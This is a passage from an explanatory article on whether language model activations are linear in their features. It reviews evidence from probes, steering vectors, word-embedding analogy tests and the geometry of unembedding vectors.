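# Are Language Model Activations Linear in Their Features? The Evidence from Probes, Steering Vectors and Vector Arithmetic

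## What does it mean for an activation to be linear in its features?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. No programmer decides what these numbers represent. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature of the input, such as its language or sentiment, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. If this is right, an experimenter can detect a feature with a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and can change the feature by adding or subtracting a vector.

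A good deal of research on explaining and controlling language models from the inside now rests on this idea. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that use the term. They found 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, bringing the total to 612 by December 2025. They also found that these papers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Distinguishing the meanings requires some knowledge of how the models work.

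### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token position. Each layer has two parts. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line, which in slightly different notation is

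h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so the vector is a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream, and the name has stuck. For a sense of scale, the LLaMA-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

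In its basic form an MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

A common choice for σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of σ are the layer's neurons, and a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron starts from a weighted sum of the coordinates of the layer's input.

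After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation: multiply the two coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Lee and colleagues go through the algebra that follows from this, which for two candidate words comes to

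log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

One kind of linear reading holds by construction at the end of the network, where the difference between the model's logits for "queen" and "king" is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. The architecture does not guarantee anything similar in earlier layers.

No nonlinear function acts on the residual stream itself. On the direct path from the σ of one MLP layer to the σ of the next, a vector goes through W₂, an addition and W₁, which are all linear, and a normalisation that rescales each layer's input to a standard size. (The attention layer in between adds its own nonlinear contribution.) One could rotate the whole residual stream, and counter-rotate every matrix that touches it, without changing any prediction, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean anything. The neurons can't be rotated this way, because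 they come straight out of σ, which acts on each one separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that neurons have a "privileged basis" and the residual stream does not. One therefore has to search for feature directions in the residual stream, whereas among the neurons a feature may line up with a single neuron, although it often doesn't.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note for interpretability researchers, argues that the many additions in a transformer's design do not make the model linear. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to the residual stream at layer 10. In a linear model, the stream at layer 20 would equal its previous value plus v, or plus some simple function of v. In a transformer, layers 11 to 20 all receive a changed input, and their outputs change in ways that depend on σ, normalisation and attention to other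 tokens. The stream at layer 20 is still a sum, but layers 11 to 20 now contribute different terms to it. The architecture therefore does not determine whether features lie along directions, which has to be tested empirically.

### The claim, term by term

The hypothesis says of an activation h that

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here b is a baseline vector common to all inputs, vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in this input. The sum runs over all features, most of which have a coefficient of zero for any given text. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the same definition in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, where a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors.

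Only the step from features to activation is linear. Whether a text is sarcastic is a complicated function of its words, and the earlier layers need nonlinear operations to compute it. The hypothesis is only about how they store the result.

Chris Olah, who helped originate the current formulation, revisited it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and found that it had conflated two ideas. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single line in the space. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah divides into "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". Composition as addition means that when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and neither vector depends on the other feature. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction, measured from a zero point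 that the baseline b may shift. Olah regards these two properties as the important ones. In his view, existing methods would need only modest changes to handle a feature with several dimensions, like a day of the week on a circle, but researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling failed.

Olah also considers requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but leaves open whether this belongs in the definition. The requirement is natural because most experiments measure this, but it is a separate property, as a small example shows.

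A text in casual French might have the activation h = 2 v_French + 1 v_informal, with b = 0 and both directions of length 1. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction. If the two directions are orthogonal, the readings are exactly 2 and 1. If the cosine between them is 0.2, the French reading is 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 and the informality reading is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. The activation is still an exact weighted sum of the two feature directions, but the readings no longer equal the weights.

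In this case, we can measure each feature exactly. For French, we replace v_French with (v_French − 0.2 v_informal) / 0.96, which is orthogonal to v_informal and has a dot product of 1 with v_French. Its dot product with the activation is exactly 2. Swapping v_French and v_informal in the formula gives the vector for informality, whose dot product with the activation is exactly 1.

| Angle between the directions | Vector used for reading | French | Informal |
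|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | the feature's own direction | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.2 | the feature's own direction | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Cosine 0.2 | the corrected vector | 2 | 1 |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, build a general theory on this distinction. They give each feature a representation vector v, which enters the sum, and a probe vector p, which reads the feature out. The reading of feature i is then Σⱼ aⱼ(pᵢ · vⱼ), and every term with j ≠ i is interference from another feature. For accurate readings, each probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but it need not resemble its own feature's representation vector. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's two vectors are almost at right angles, though this doesn't happen if all the vectors must have length 1. It is therefore a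 little imprecise to speak of "the direction" for French. A classifier trained to detect French may learn p, while someone steering the model toward French should add v.

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition, the subject of a later section), no choice of probe vectors can cancel every overlap, and reading works only because few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(m/k). With weighted sums, the number needed grows almost as k² times a similar logarithm. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for weighted sums. Linear reading therefore demands considerably more of a model than linear addition does.

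Overlap is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, where a classifier can be very accurate despite quite a lot of interference. With a cosine of 0.2, an informal English text (French 0, informality 1) gets a French reading of 0.2 and the casual French one gets 2.2, so any threshold in between classifies both correctly.

Three tools recur in the experiments. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to activations while the model runs to change its output. Ablation means removing an activation's component along a direction to see what the model loses. For the overlapping pair above, steering with 3 v_informal raises the informality reading from 1.4 to 4.4, as intended, but also raises the French reading from 2.2 to 2.8. Ablating v_French instead reduces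 the French reading to zero but also lowers the informality reading from 1.4 to 0.96.

### A feature that no weighted sum can read

Linear probes cannot detect some features even when the activation is an exact sum of feature vectors. Suppose each text is either English or French, and either formal or informal. The four combinations have the activations b (English, formal), b + v_French (French, formal), b + v_informal (English, informal) and b + v_French + v_informal (French, informal). No linear probe can detect the exclusive-or of the two features (French or informal, but not both), which is true of the second and third activations and false of the first and fourth.

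If some weighted sum scored the true cases above a threshold t and the false cases at or below it, the two true cases' scores would add up to more than 2t, and the two false cases' scores would add up to at most 2t. But the second and third activations add up to 2b + v_French + v_informal, and so do the first and fourth. Any weighted sum must therefore give both pairs the same total score, so no such weights and threshold exist.

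A layer with a nonlinearity can compute the exclusive-or and add the result to the stream along a new direction, where a probe can read it. A probe's failure therefore applies only to one description of the content at one place in the model, and another description may succeed. Lee and colleagues cite a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. The two descriptions differ by an exclusive-or, since a piece's colour follows from whose piece it is and which colour is to move. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

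### Strong and weak versions

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions of the claim that features correspond to directions. The weak version is that "some or many" of the features a network uses do, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority do. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative, because many successes are little evidence about cases nobody has examined.

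One of Smith's reasons for doubt is that a system's knowledge need not be stored in any one place. A network that always moves the knight correctly in chess might have a direction for the rule about knights, or it might have a collection of circuits that produce legal knight moves without any single vector representing the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". Smith also conceded in the comments that the evidence for the weak version shows only something like "one can often find examples", which is less than the essay's wording suggests.

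One solid counterexample refutes the claim that all features are directions, and Lee and colleagues count several in the literature. The claim that some features are directions fails as a scientific hypothesis because it can't be refuted this way. A defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of those meant.

The strong version of the hypothesis has no content unless something limits what counts as a feature. Suppose that activations for informal French contain an extra vector that appears in neither formal French nor informal English. The vectors for French and informality then don't add up to the full activation. But if we count "French slang" as a feature and give it the extra vector, the sum is exact again. We can always add a feature in this way. Smith's essay has a similar case with three colours and three shapes, where the activations can be described with six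 directions that combine or nine that don't. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, which seemed too loose, and as properties that humans understand, which would exclude any property a model has learned but humans have not discovered. They provisionally settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Experiments mostly avoid the problem by picking the feature in advance.

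### Forming a representation and using it

Suppose a linear probe on a model's layer 15 activations perfectly detects whether text is French. This shows that the model encodes this information along the probe's direction by layer 15, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that direction. They might compute the language from another part of the activation, or might not need it for the task.

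Lee and colleagues call these the formation of a representation and its use, and they find that the literature often conflates them. Probes give evidence about formation. To test use, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation so that it represents a different value of the feature, then check whether the model's output changes in the corresponding way. If the model uses the French direction, replacing it with the English one should make the model continue in English, ideally in the same casual tone.

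They therefore propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer or other location, the feature, and the dataset on which the claim is supposed to hold, and say whether it concerns formation or use. A claim about formation is true if there are a matrix W and an offset c such that Wh + c predicts the feature on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. A claim about use starts from such a representation, specifies an intervention, and is true if the intervention produces the expected change in output. Unlike "Models represent language linearly," the claim "At layer 15 of this model, a weighted sum tells French from English with under 2 percent error on news articles" meets these requirements and could be shown to be false.

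The survey illustrates why each item is needed. It covers two studies of gender, one on word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other on bias in sentences about a nurse, and a result from the first may not hold for the second. The layer matters too. The mathematical arguments for linear structure that Lee and colleagues review apply to the last layer, just before the unembedding, where the model itself applies a linear map to produce its output. In experiments, probes tend to be most accurate and steering most effective in the middle of the network; in one study of a 28-layer model, the best layer was the fifteenth. The non-linear representations in the survey appeared most often at the last layer, the opposite of what the theory suggests, and Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. The longest list in their classification is of papers that assume linearity to justify a method,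 often for features and layers on which nobody had tested it.

The proposal clearly improves on the slogan, but its definition of formation covers only reading. If the extra vector for informal French is orthogonal to the other two, probes for French and for informality would both be perfectly accurate. Both claims would then pass Lee and colleagues' test, even though the activation for informal French would not be the sum of what French and informality contribute separately. To find out whether features add, an experimenter has to compare inputs in which they occur separately with inputs in which they occur together.

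## Does king minus man plus woman give queen?

The words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" allow such a comparison because they cover all four combinations of two features, gender and royalty. If features add and the vector for "man" is b, then "woman" is b + v_female, "king" is b + v_royal and "queen" is b + v_royal + v_female. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves v_royal, and adding "woman" gives exactly the vector for "queen", so the four points form a parallelogram.

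Researchers tried this arithmetic on word embeddings several years before the first transformer. An embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known model, word2vec, which has two versions. The skip-gram version learns its vectors by predicting a word's neighbours from the word. The other version averages the neighbours' vectors and predicts the word in the middle. Neither has a nonlinear hidden layer, which reduced the computation enough to train them on six billion words of news. GloVe, which three Stanford researchers released in 2014, fits its vectors directly to counts of how often words occur near each other.

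The king and queen example came from earlier work on a different network. To test such regularities more broadly, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", covering 14 relations such as city and state, singular and plural, or adjective and superlative. To answer a question, the offset method computes b − a + c and chooses the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Synonyms of the expected word count as wrong. The best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 coordinates each, got 65.6 percent right, while random guessing among a million words would get almost none right. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs added about ten percentage points, so the offset of a single pair is evidently a noisy estimate of the relation. Some of the published examples are wrong, such as the offset from Japan to sushi, which gave tapas when applied to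 France.

### A worked example

Suppose that word vectors have three coordinates, with man = (4, 1, 0), woman = (4, 3, 1) and king = (1, 0, 5). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2, 1), and adding it to "king" gives (1, 2, 6). The four words would form a parallelogram if "queen" were at (1, 2, 6), but we place it at (3, 1, 5). We also add an unrelated word, castle = (0, −3, 5).

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product of "queen" and (1, 2, 6) is 3 + 2 + 30 = 35, and their lengths are √35 and √41, so their cosine is 0.92.

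| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, 2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0, 5) | 0.95 |
| queen | (3, 1, 5) | 0.92 |
| castle | (0, −3, 5) | 0.64 |
| woman | (4, 3, 1) | 0.49 |
| man | (4, 1, 0) | 0.23 |

The word nearest to king minus man plus woman is "king" itself. But Mikolov and colleagues exclude the three words in the question from the search, so "queen" comes first and the answer counts as correct. The offset from "king" to "queen" is (2, 1, 0). It is as long as the offset from "man" to "woman", but the cosine between the two is only 0.4.

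### Accuracy depends on the relation

GloVe answered about 75 percent of the original questions correctly but, as Lee and colleagues recount, fewer than 30 percent of those in a larger set called BATS. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), who introduced BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, provide the cleanest comparison. They trained GloVe themselves and, with the same settings, got 80.4 percent on the original set and 28.5 percent on BATS, because the BATS questions were harder.

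BATS has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, split equally among four types: inflection (student, students), word formation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms and parts of a whole, and encyclopedic facts such as capitals and the sounds animals make. The original set is much less balanced, with capitals and their countries making up 57 percent of its semantic questions. Those questions are also easy. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) found that word2vec correctly answered 90.5 percent of the questions on capitals of well-known countries, but 14.6 percent of those on currencies.

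The differences within a type can be just as large. Gladkova and colleagues also built vectors from word counts. At best, these gave the right answer to 79 percent of the questions about capitals and 71 percent of those about regular plurals, but to none of the questions that go from an animal to its shelter (fox, den) or from a noun to its "-less" form (life, lifeless). An average score across such relations mostly reflects which ones the test's designers included.

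### The excluded words

The method almost never works without the rule that the answer can't be one of the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the original questions on word2vec without this rule. The nearest vector was the word to be transformed ("king" in our example) in 93 percent of cases, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5 percent.

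With the rule in place, a correct answer may depend little on the offset. Linzen ignored the example pair and answered with the nearest neighbour of the third word, which solved 70 percent of the plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45 percent. In the invented vectors above, the nearest neighbour of "king" is "queen", so the answer would be "queen" even without the arithmetic.

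Levy and Goldberg had given an algebraic reason for this. If all vectors have length 1, the offset method chooses the word x that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

and a single large term can decide the matter. Asked what is to Baghdad as England is to London, word2vec gives Mosul, which isn't a country but is very close to Baghdad. When Levy and Goldberg instead chose the word whose offset from the third word pointed most nearly the right way, regardless of distance, accuracy on the original set dropped from 62.7 to 14.5 percent. That criterion is a harsh one, since in a large vocabulary many distant words will lie in roughly the right direction. It does show how much of the work closeness was doing.

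Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on the BATS analogy test set, where accuracy fell as the answer got farther from the source word. They also tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten different example pairs. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The pair "acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", and "adjust" and "readjust" gave "marrying".

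The method returns "king" because the offset from "man" to "woman" differs too much in direction from the offset from "king" to "queen". The offsets are not too short. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured them in word2vec and found them about as long as the word vectors. They also show that when all word vectors have the same length and the two offsets are equally long, the sum lands nearer to "queen" than to "king" only if the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. For inflections, the best type of relation in word2vec, the average cosine is about 0.3.

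### What survives

A cosine of 0.3 is far from parallel, but it is well above the average of zero for offsets between randomly chosen words in the same space. Linzen's baselines also don't account for the whole score. On one set of word2vec vectors, the offset method answered 60 percent of the original questions correctly, compared with 24 percent for choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word and 31 percent for choosing the word closest to both the second and the third.

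Some of the remaining parallelism comes from a cruder source. Country names cluster in one region of the space and capitals in another, so any arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. To separate this from a real relation, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation. If France is b + v_French and Paris is b + v_French + v_capital, subtraction cancels v_French and leaves v_capital. The arrow from France to Beijing would keep a leftover Chinese component and lose a French one, so shuffled offsets should be less parallel than true ones. Their measure, pairing consistency, is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, with 0.5 meaning no difference. For GloVe on BATS they report:

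| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.345 | 0.860 |
| Word formation | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0.237 | 0.710 |
| Encyclopedic | 28.1% | 12.2% | 0.255 | 0.623 |
| Dictionary | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.550 |

Number and tense therefore behave approximately like features that add. Encyclopedic facts score higher on the usual test than word formation, but their pairing consistency is lower, and clustering probably explains the difference. In word2vec, the average cosine for encyclopedic offsets fell only from 0.198 to 0.170 after shuffling, while the average for inflections fell from 0.295 to 0.111.

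The failure on synonyms is unsurprising, because synonymy is symmetric and no single offset can represent a symmetric relation. If the offset from "sofa" to "couch" is v, the offset from "couch" to "sofa" is −v, yet both lead from a word to its synonym.

A poor score also doesn't mean that the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues compared the offset method with one that trains a classifier on many examples of the target class (sister, wife, woman) and then looks for a word in that class close to "king". The classifier method was considerably more accurate on BATS, and its accuracy didn't change when the question words were allowed as answers.

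### From word counts to parallel offsets

Levy and Goldberg also tried the analogies on vectors that no neural network had produced. Each word got one coordinate for every context it could appear in, a context being a particular word at a particular position nearby. The value of the coordinate was the pointwise mutual information of the word w and the context c, with negative values set to zero:

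PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

The pointwise mutual information of two words is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. With a scoring rule that multiplies the three similarities instead of adding them, vectors built from these values answered 68.2 percent of the original analogy questions correctly, and word2vec answered 66.7 percent. The regularities are already in the co-occurrence counts, and word2vec preserves them in far fewer dimensions.

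It does so because of how it learns. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a training method for skip-gram called negative sampling. In this method the model has to tell real pairs of a word and a context from random ones, with k random pairs for each real one. Its score for a pair is the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, which it treats as the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. Real pairs turn up in proportion to P(w, c) and random ones in proportion to k P(w) P(c), so the best possible score is

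log [P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c))] = PMI(w, c) − log k

Training therefore pushes the dot products toward the entries of the PMI table, minus a constant. In mathematical terms, the vectors approximately factor the table, which means that two lists of short vectors approximate a very large grid of numbers. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg derived this in a second 2014 paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

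Parallelograms follow from this when two pairs of words have matching frequency ratios. Suppose "beard" makes up 8 in every 10,000 words near "man" and 1 in 10,000 near "woman", and 16 near "king" and 2 near "queen". The ratio is 8 in both cases. Because PMI is a logarithm, moving from "man" to "woman" lowers the PMI with "beard" by log 8, and so does moving from "king" to "queen". "Throne" is much more common near royalty, but if it is equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman", the change is zero for both pairs. If the ratios match for every context, the offset from "man" to "woman" has the same dot product with every context vector as the offset from "king" to "queen". The two offsets must then be equal, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

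Arora and colleagues (2016) and Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) both built theories of analogy on these ratios. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the argument is exact only if the ratios are exactly equal and the embedding keeps every dimension of the PMI table. Real embeddings keep only a few hundred. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. That assumption implies that all the main patterns in the table are equally strong, but their strengths vary widely in Wikipedia text.

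### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues start instead from a model of words. In it, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute independently affects how often the word appears near other words. Changing "king" to "queen" multiplies the rate of co-occurrence with "beard" by some factor, and changing "man" to "woman" multiplies it by the same factor. The constant ratios follow from the assumption that attributes act independently.

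Since the attributes contribute independent factors, the logarithm of their product is a sum. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d attributes the PMI table fits into at most d + 1 dimensions, and that each word's vector is a constant plus one contribution per attribute. This is the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis, derived from an assumption about text. Analogies form exact parallelograms however strong or weak the attributes are.

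Without the logarithm, the ratios are products, and multiplying them out produces terms for combinations of attributes, such as an extra term for being both royal and female. These terms enter the embedding as it gains dimensions and distort the parallelograms. Consistent with the theory, embeddings of the logarithmic table built from Wikipedia counts solved more analogies than embeddings of the raw table. Their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added, whereas the theory predicts that accuracy falls for the raw table.

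The model also explains why analogies still work even after one deletes every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With 8 attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table. Deleting each word's co-occurrence with its counterpart of the other gender changes only 256 entries, or 0.4 percent, and the position of "queen" depends on its co-occurrences with all the other words. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the paired words' co-occurrences from the Wikipedia table and lost little accuracy. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies also still worked despite random noise and the removal of 85 percent of the vocabulary. The vocabulary test matters because no real language has a word for every combination of attributes.

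The doubtful assumption is that attributes are independent. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several senses complicate it, and that some attributes form hierarchies. Random noise could explain why real offsets are only roughly parallel, but it would not obviously explain why inflections do so much better than word formation. It seems more likely that some attributes interact. For example, "reapply" just means to apply again, but someone who remarries has usually been divorced or widowed, and the words around "remarry" will reflect that.

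## Does vector arithmetic work inside a transformer?

In word2vec, the word "king" has one vector. A transformer with 32 layers has 33 for each occurrence of the word: a starting vector from its table and a new activation after every layer. The starting vector is the same in every text, but from the first attention layer on, the activations also depend on the preceding words. The activation at "bank" can therefore reflect the river in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", where "river" comes later.

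The later layers also have to produce a prediction of the next token. In "the king of France", the last layer's activation at "king" must therefore give "of" a high score, and it may retain little about kings. Repeating the analogy test in a transformer thus requires choosing a sentence, a layer and a token position for each word.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested vector arithmetic on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. They put every word of a relation after the same phrase, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries, and took the activation at the word's last token. Then they checked, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China was nearest to Beijing among all the words in that test. The arithmetic gave the right word 47 percent of the time. Having far fewer candidates than word2vec's vocabulary made the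 test easier, though counting the words in the question as possible answers made it harder.

The activation at "Athens" also holds information about spelling, capital letters and much else that has nothing to do with Greece, which may not cancel in the subtraction. To filter it out, Feucht and colleagues used the model's weights. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has a matrix that determines what it copies from one position to another. Some heads copy the meaning of a word, and others copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied every activation by the sum, which raised accuracy to 80 percent. On capitals, the arithmetic then did as well as the model did when given five worked examples. For changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, the token-copying heads were more useful.

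The parallelograms exist, but much of the activation obscures them. The arithmetic worked no worse with only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions, so it needs only a small part of the space.

### Counterfactual pairs

A transformer has a second set of fixed word vectors in its unembedding. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for shared directions there, again in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction if the vector differences for all its pairs point the same way. This condition is weaker than a parallelogram, which also requires the differences to be equally long.

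A shared direction lets us read the concept from the final activation h. If the unembedding difference u_queen − u_king is a multiple α of a gender direction g, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are α(h · g). The log odds of "woman" over "man" are also a multiple of h · g, so the same weighted sum of h's entries works for every gender pair that shares the direction.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. Most were relations from BATS, such as verb forms, plurals and capitals, and the rest included four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. They could only use words that are single tokens, which ruled out "princess" (the tokens are "prin" and "cess") and left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and measured how far its own difference extended along that average. They did the same for 100,000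 random pairs of words.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part (bus, seats). This relation is also one of the dictionary relations in BATS, the group on which word embeddings do worst.

However, random pairs are a lenient comparison because they can't distinguish a real relation from clustering, as the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues can. Clustering probably accounts for some of the alignment of the capitals.

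### The causal inner product

Training does not determine the angles between feature directions. Suppose that among the word vectors, the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for French is (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, which would suggest that the two concepts are related. If we subtract the second coordinate of every word vector from its first, gender stays at (1, 0) but French moves to (0, 1), making the two directions orthogonal.

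To compensate, we add the first coordinate of every final activation to its second, so that (2, 3) becomes (2, 5). The dot products of this activation with the two directions are still 2 and 5. The dot products are also unchanged for every other activation and word, so the model makes the same predictions in both versions. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it has the same value for both.

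Park and colleagues therefore choose the geometry by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product,

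⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

with the matrix M chosen so that the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. In the example, it is the ordinary dot product after the change of coordinates.

This choice also connects reading with steering. In the original coordinates, adding the gender direction (1, 0) to an activation raises its dot products with gender and French by 1 each. The vector that changes gender alone is (1, −1), whose dot products with the two directions are 1 and 0. In the new coordinates, the gender direction (1, 0) can be used both to read gender and to change it alone. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying a concept's reading direction by M gives the vector that steers that concept without changing any separable one. In the terms of Garg and colleagues, multiplying by M converts a probe vector into a representation vector.

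To find M in a real model, Park and colleagues assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. For M, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. This amounts to whitening, or stretching and squeezing the cloud of vectors until it is equally wide in every direction. The assumption also permits other choices of M, and they say they have no principle for selecting among them.

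They tried the resulting steering vectors on 15 sentences that call for "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the vector for female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". When they added enough of it, "queen" became the most likely next word. In another sentence, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman".

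These demonstrations are less independent than they seem. Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (u_queen − u_king), which is the same in all 15 sentences. The result is another test of how the word vectors are positioned relative to each other, and provides little evidence about how the model processes a sentence.

### Orthogonal by default

Most pairs of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. This is consistent with the theory, but Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that it would happen even if the theory were false. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, so random vectors are also nearly orthogonal.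 Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to orthogonal.

Golechha and colleagues mostly examined a follow-up paper from the same group, which reported that the vector for a category such as "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from that category to a subcategory such as "mammal". They ran its code on categories made of unrelated words and saw the same geometry, then saw it again with a random, untrained unembedding. Even "joy" and "sadness" appeared orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

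An author of the follow-up paper replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. The author said that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy, and that when one was included, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times what would be expected by chance. The author agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and added some. With shuffled word vectors, the right angles persisted as long as the larger category contained the smaller one's words. When the two estimates used separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones. Lee and colleagues are still sceptical and consider much of the contrast with random vectors trivial.

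Near-orthogonality is weak evidence at best, because unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal by default. This objection does not affect the evidence for shared directions, since unrelated differences between words would also be nearly orthogonal, and the differences within each of 26 concepts were not.

More seriously, all this concerns only the last step of the model's computation. Park and colleagues write that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most of that computation takes place.

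### An MLP layer that adds "capital of"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the arithmetic in the intermediate layers. In one example, they gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the capital of one country and asked it for the capital of Poland. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation to show which tokens score highest. At the last position of the prompt, the top token was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, and the output of layer 19's MLP caused the change.

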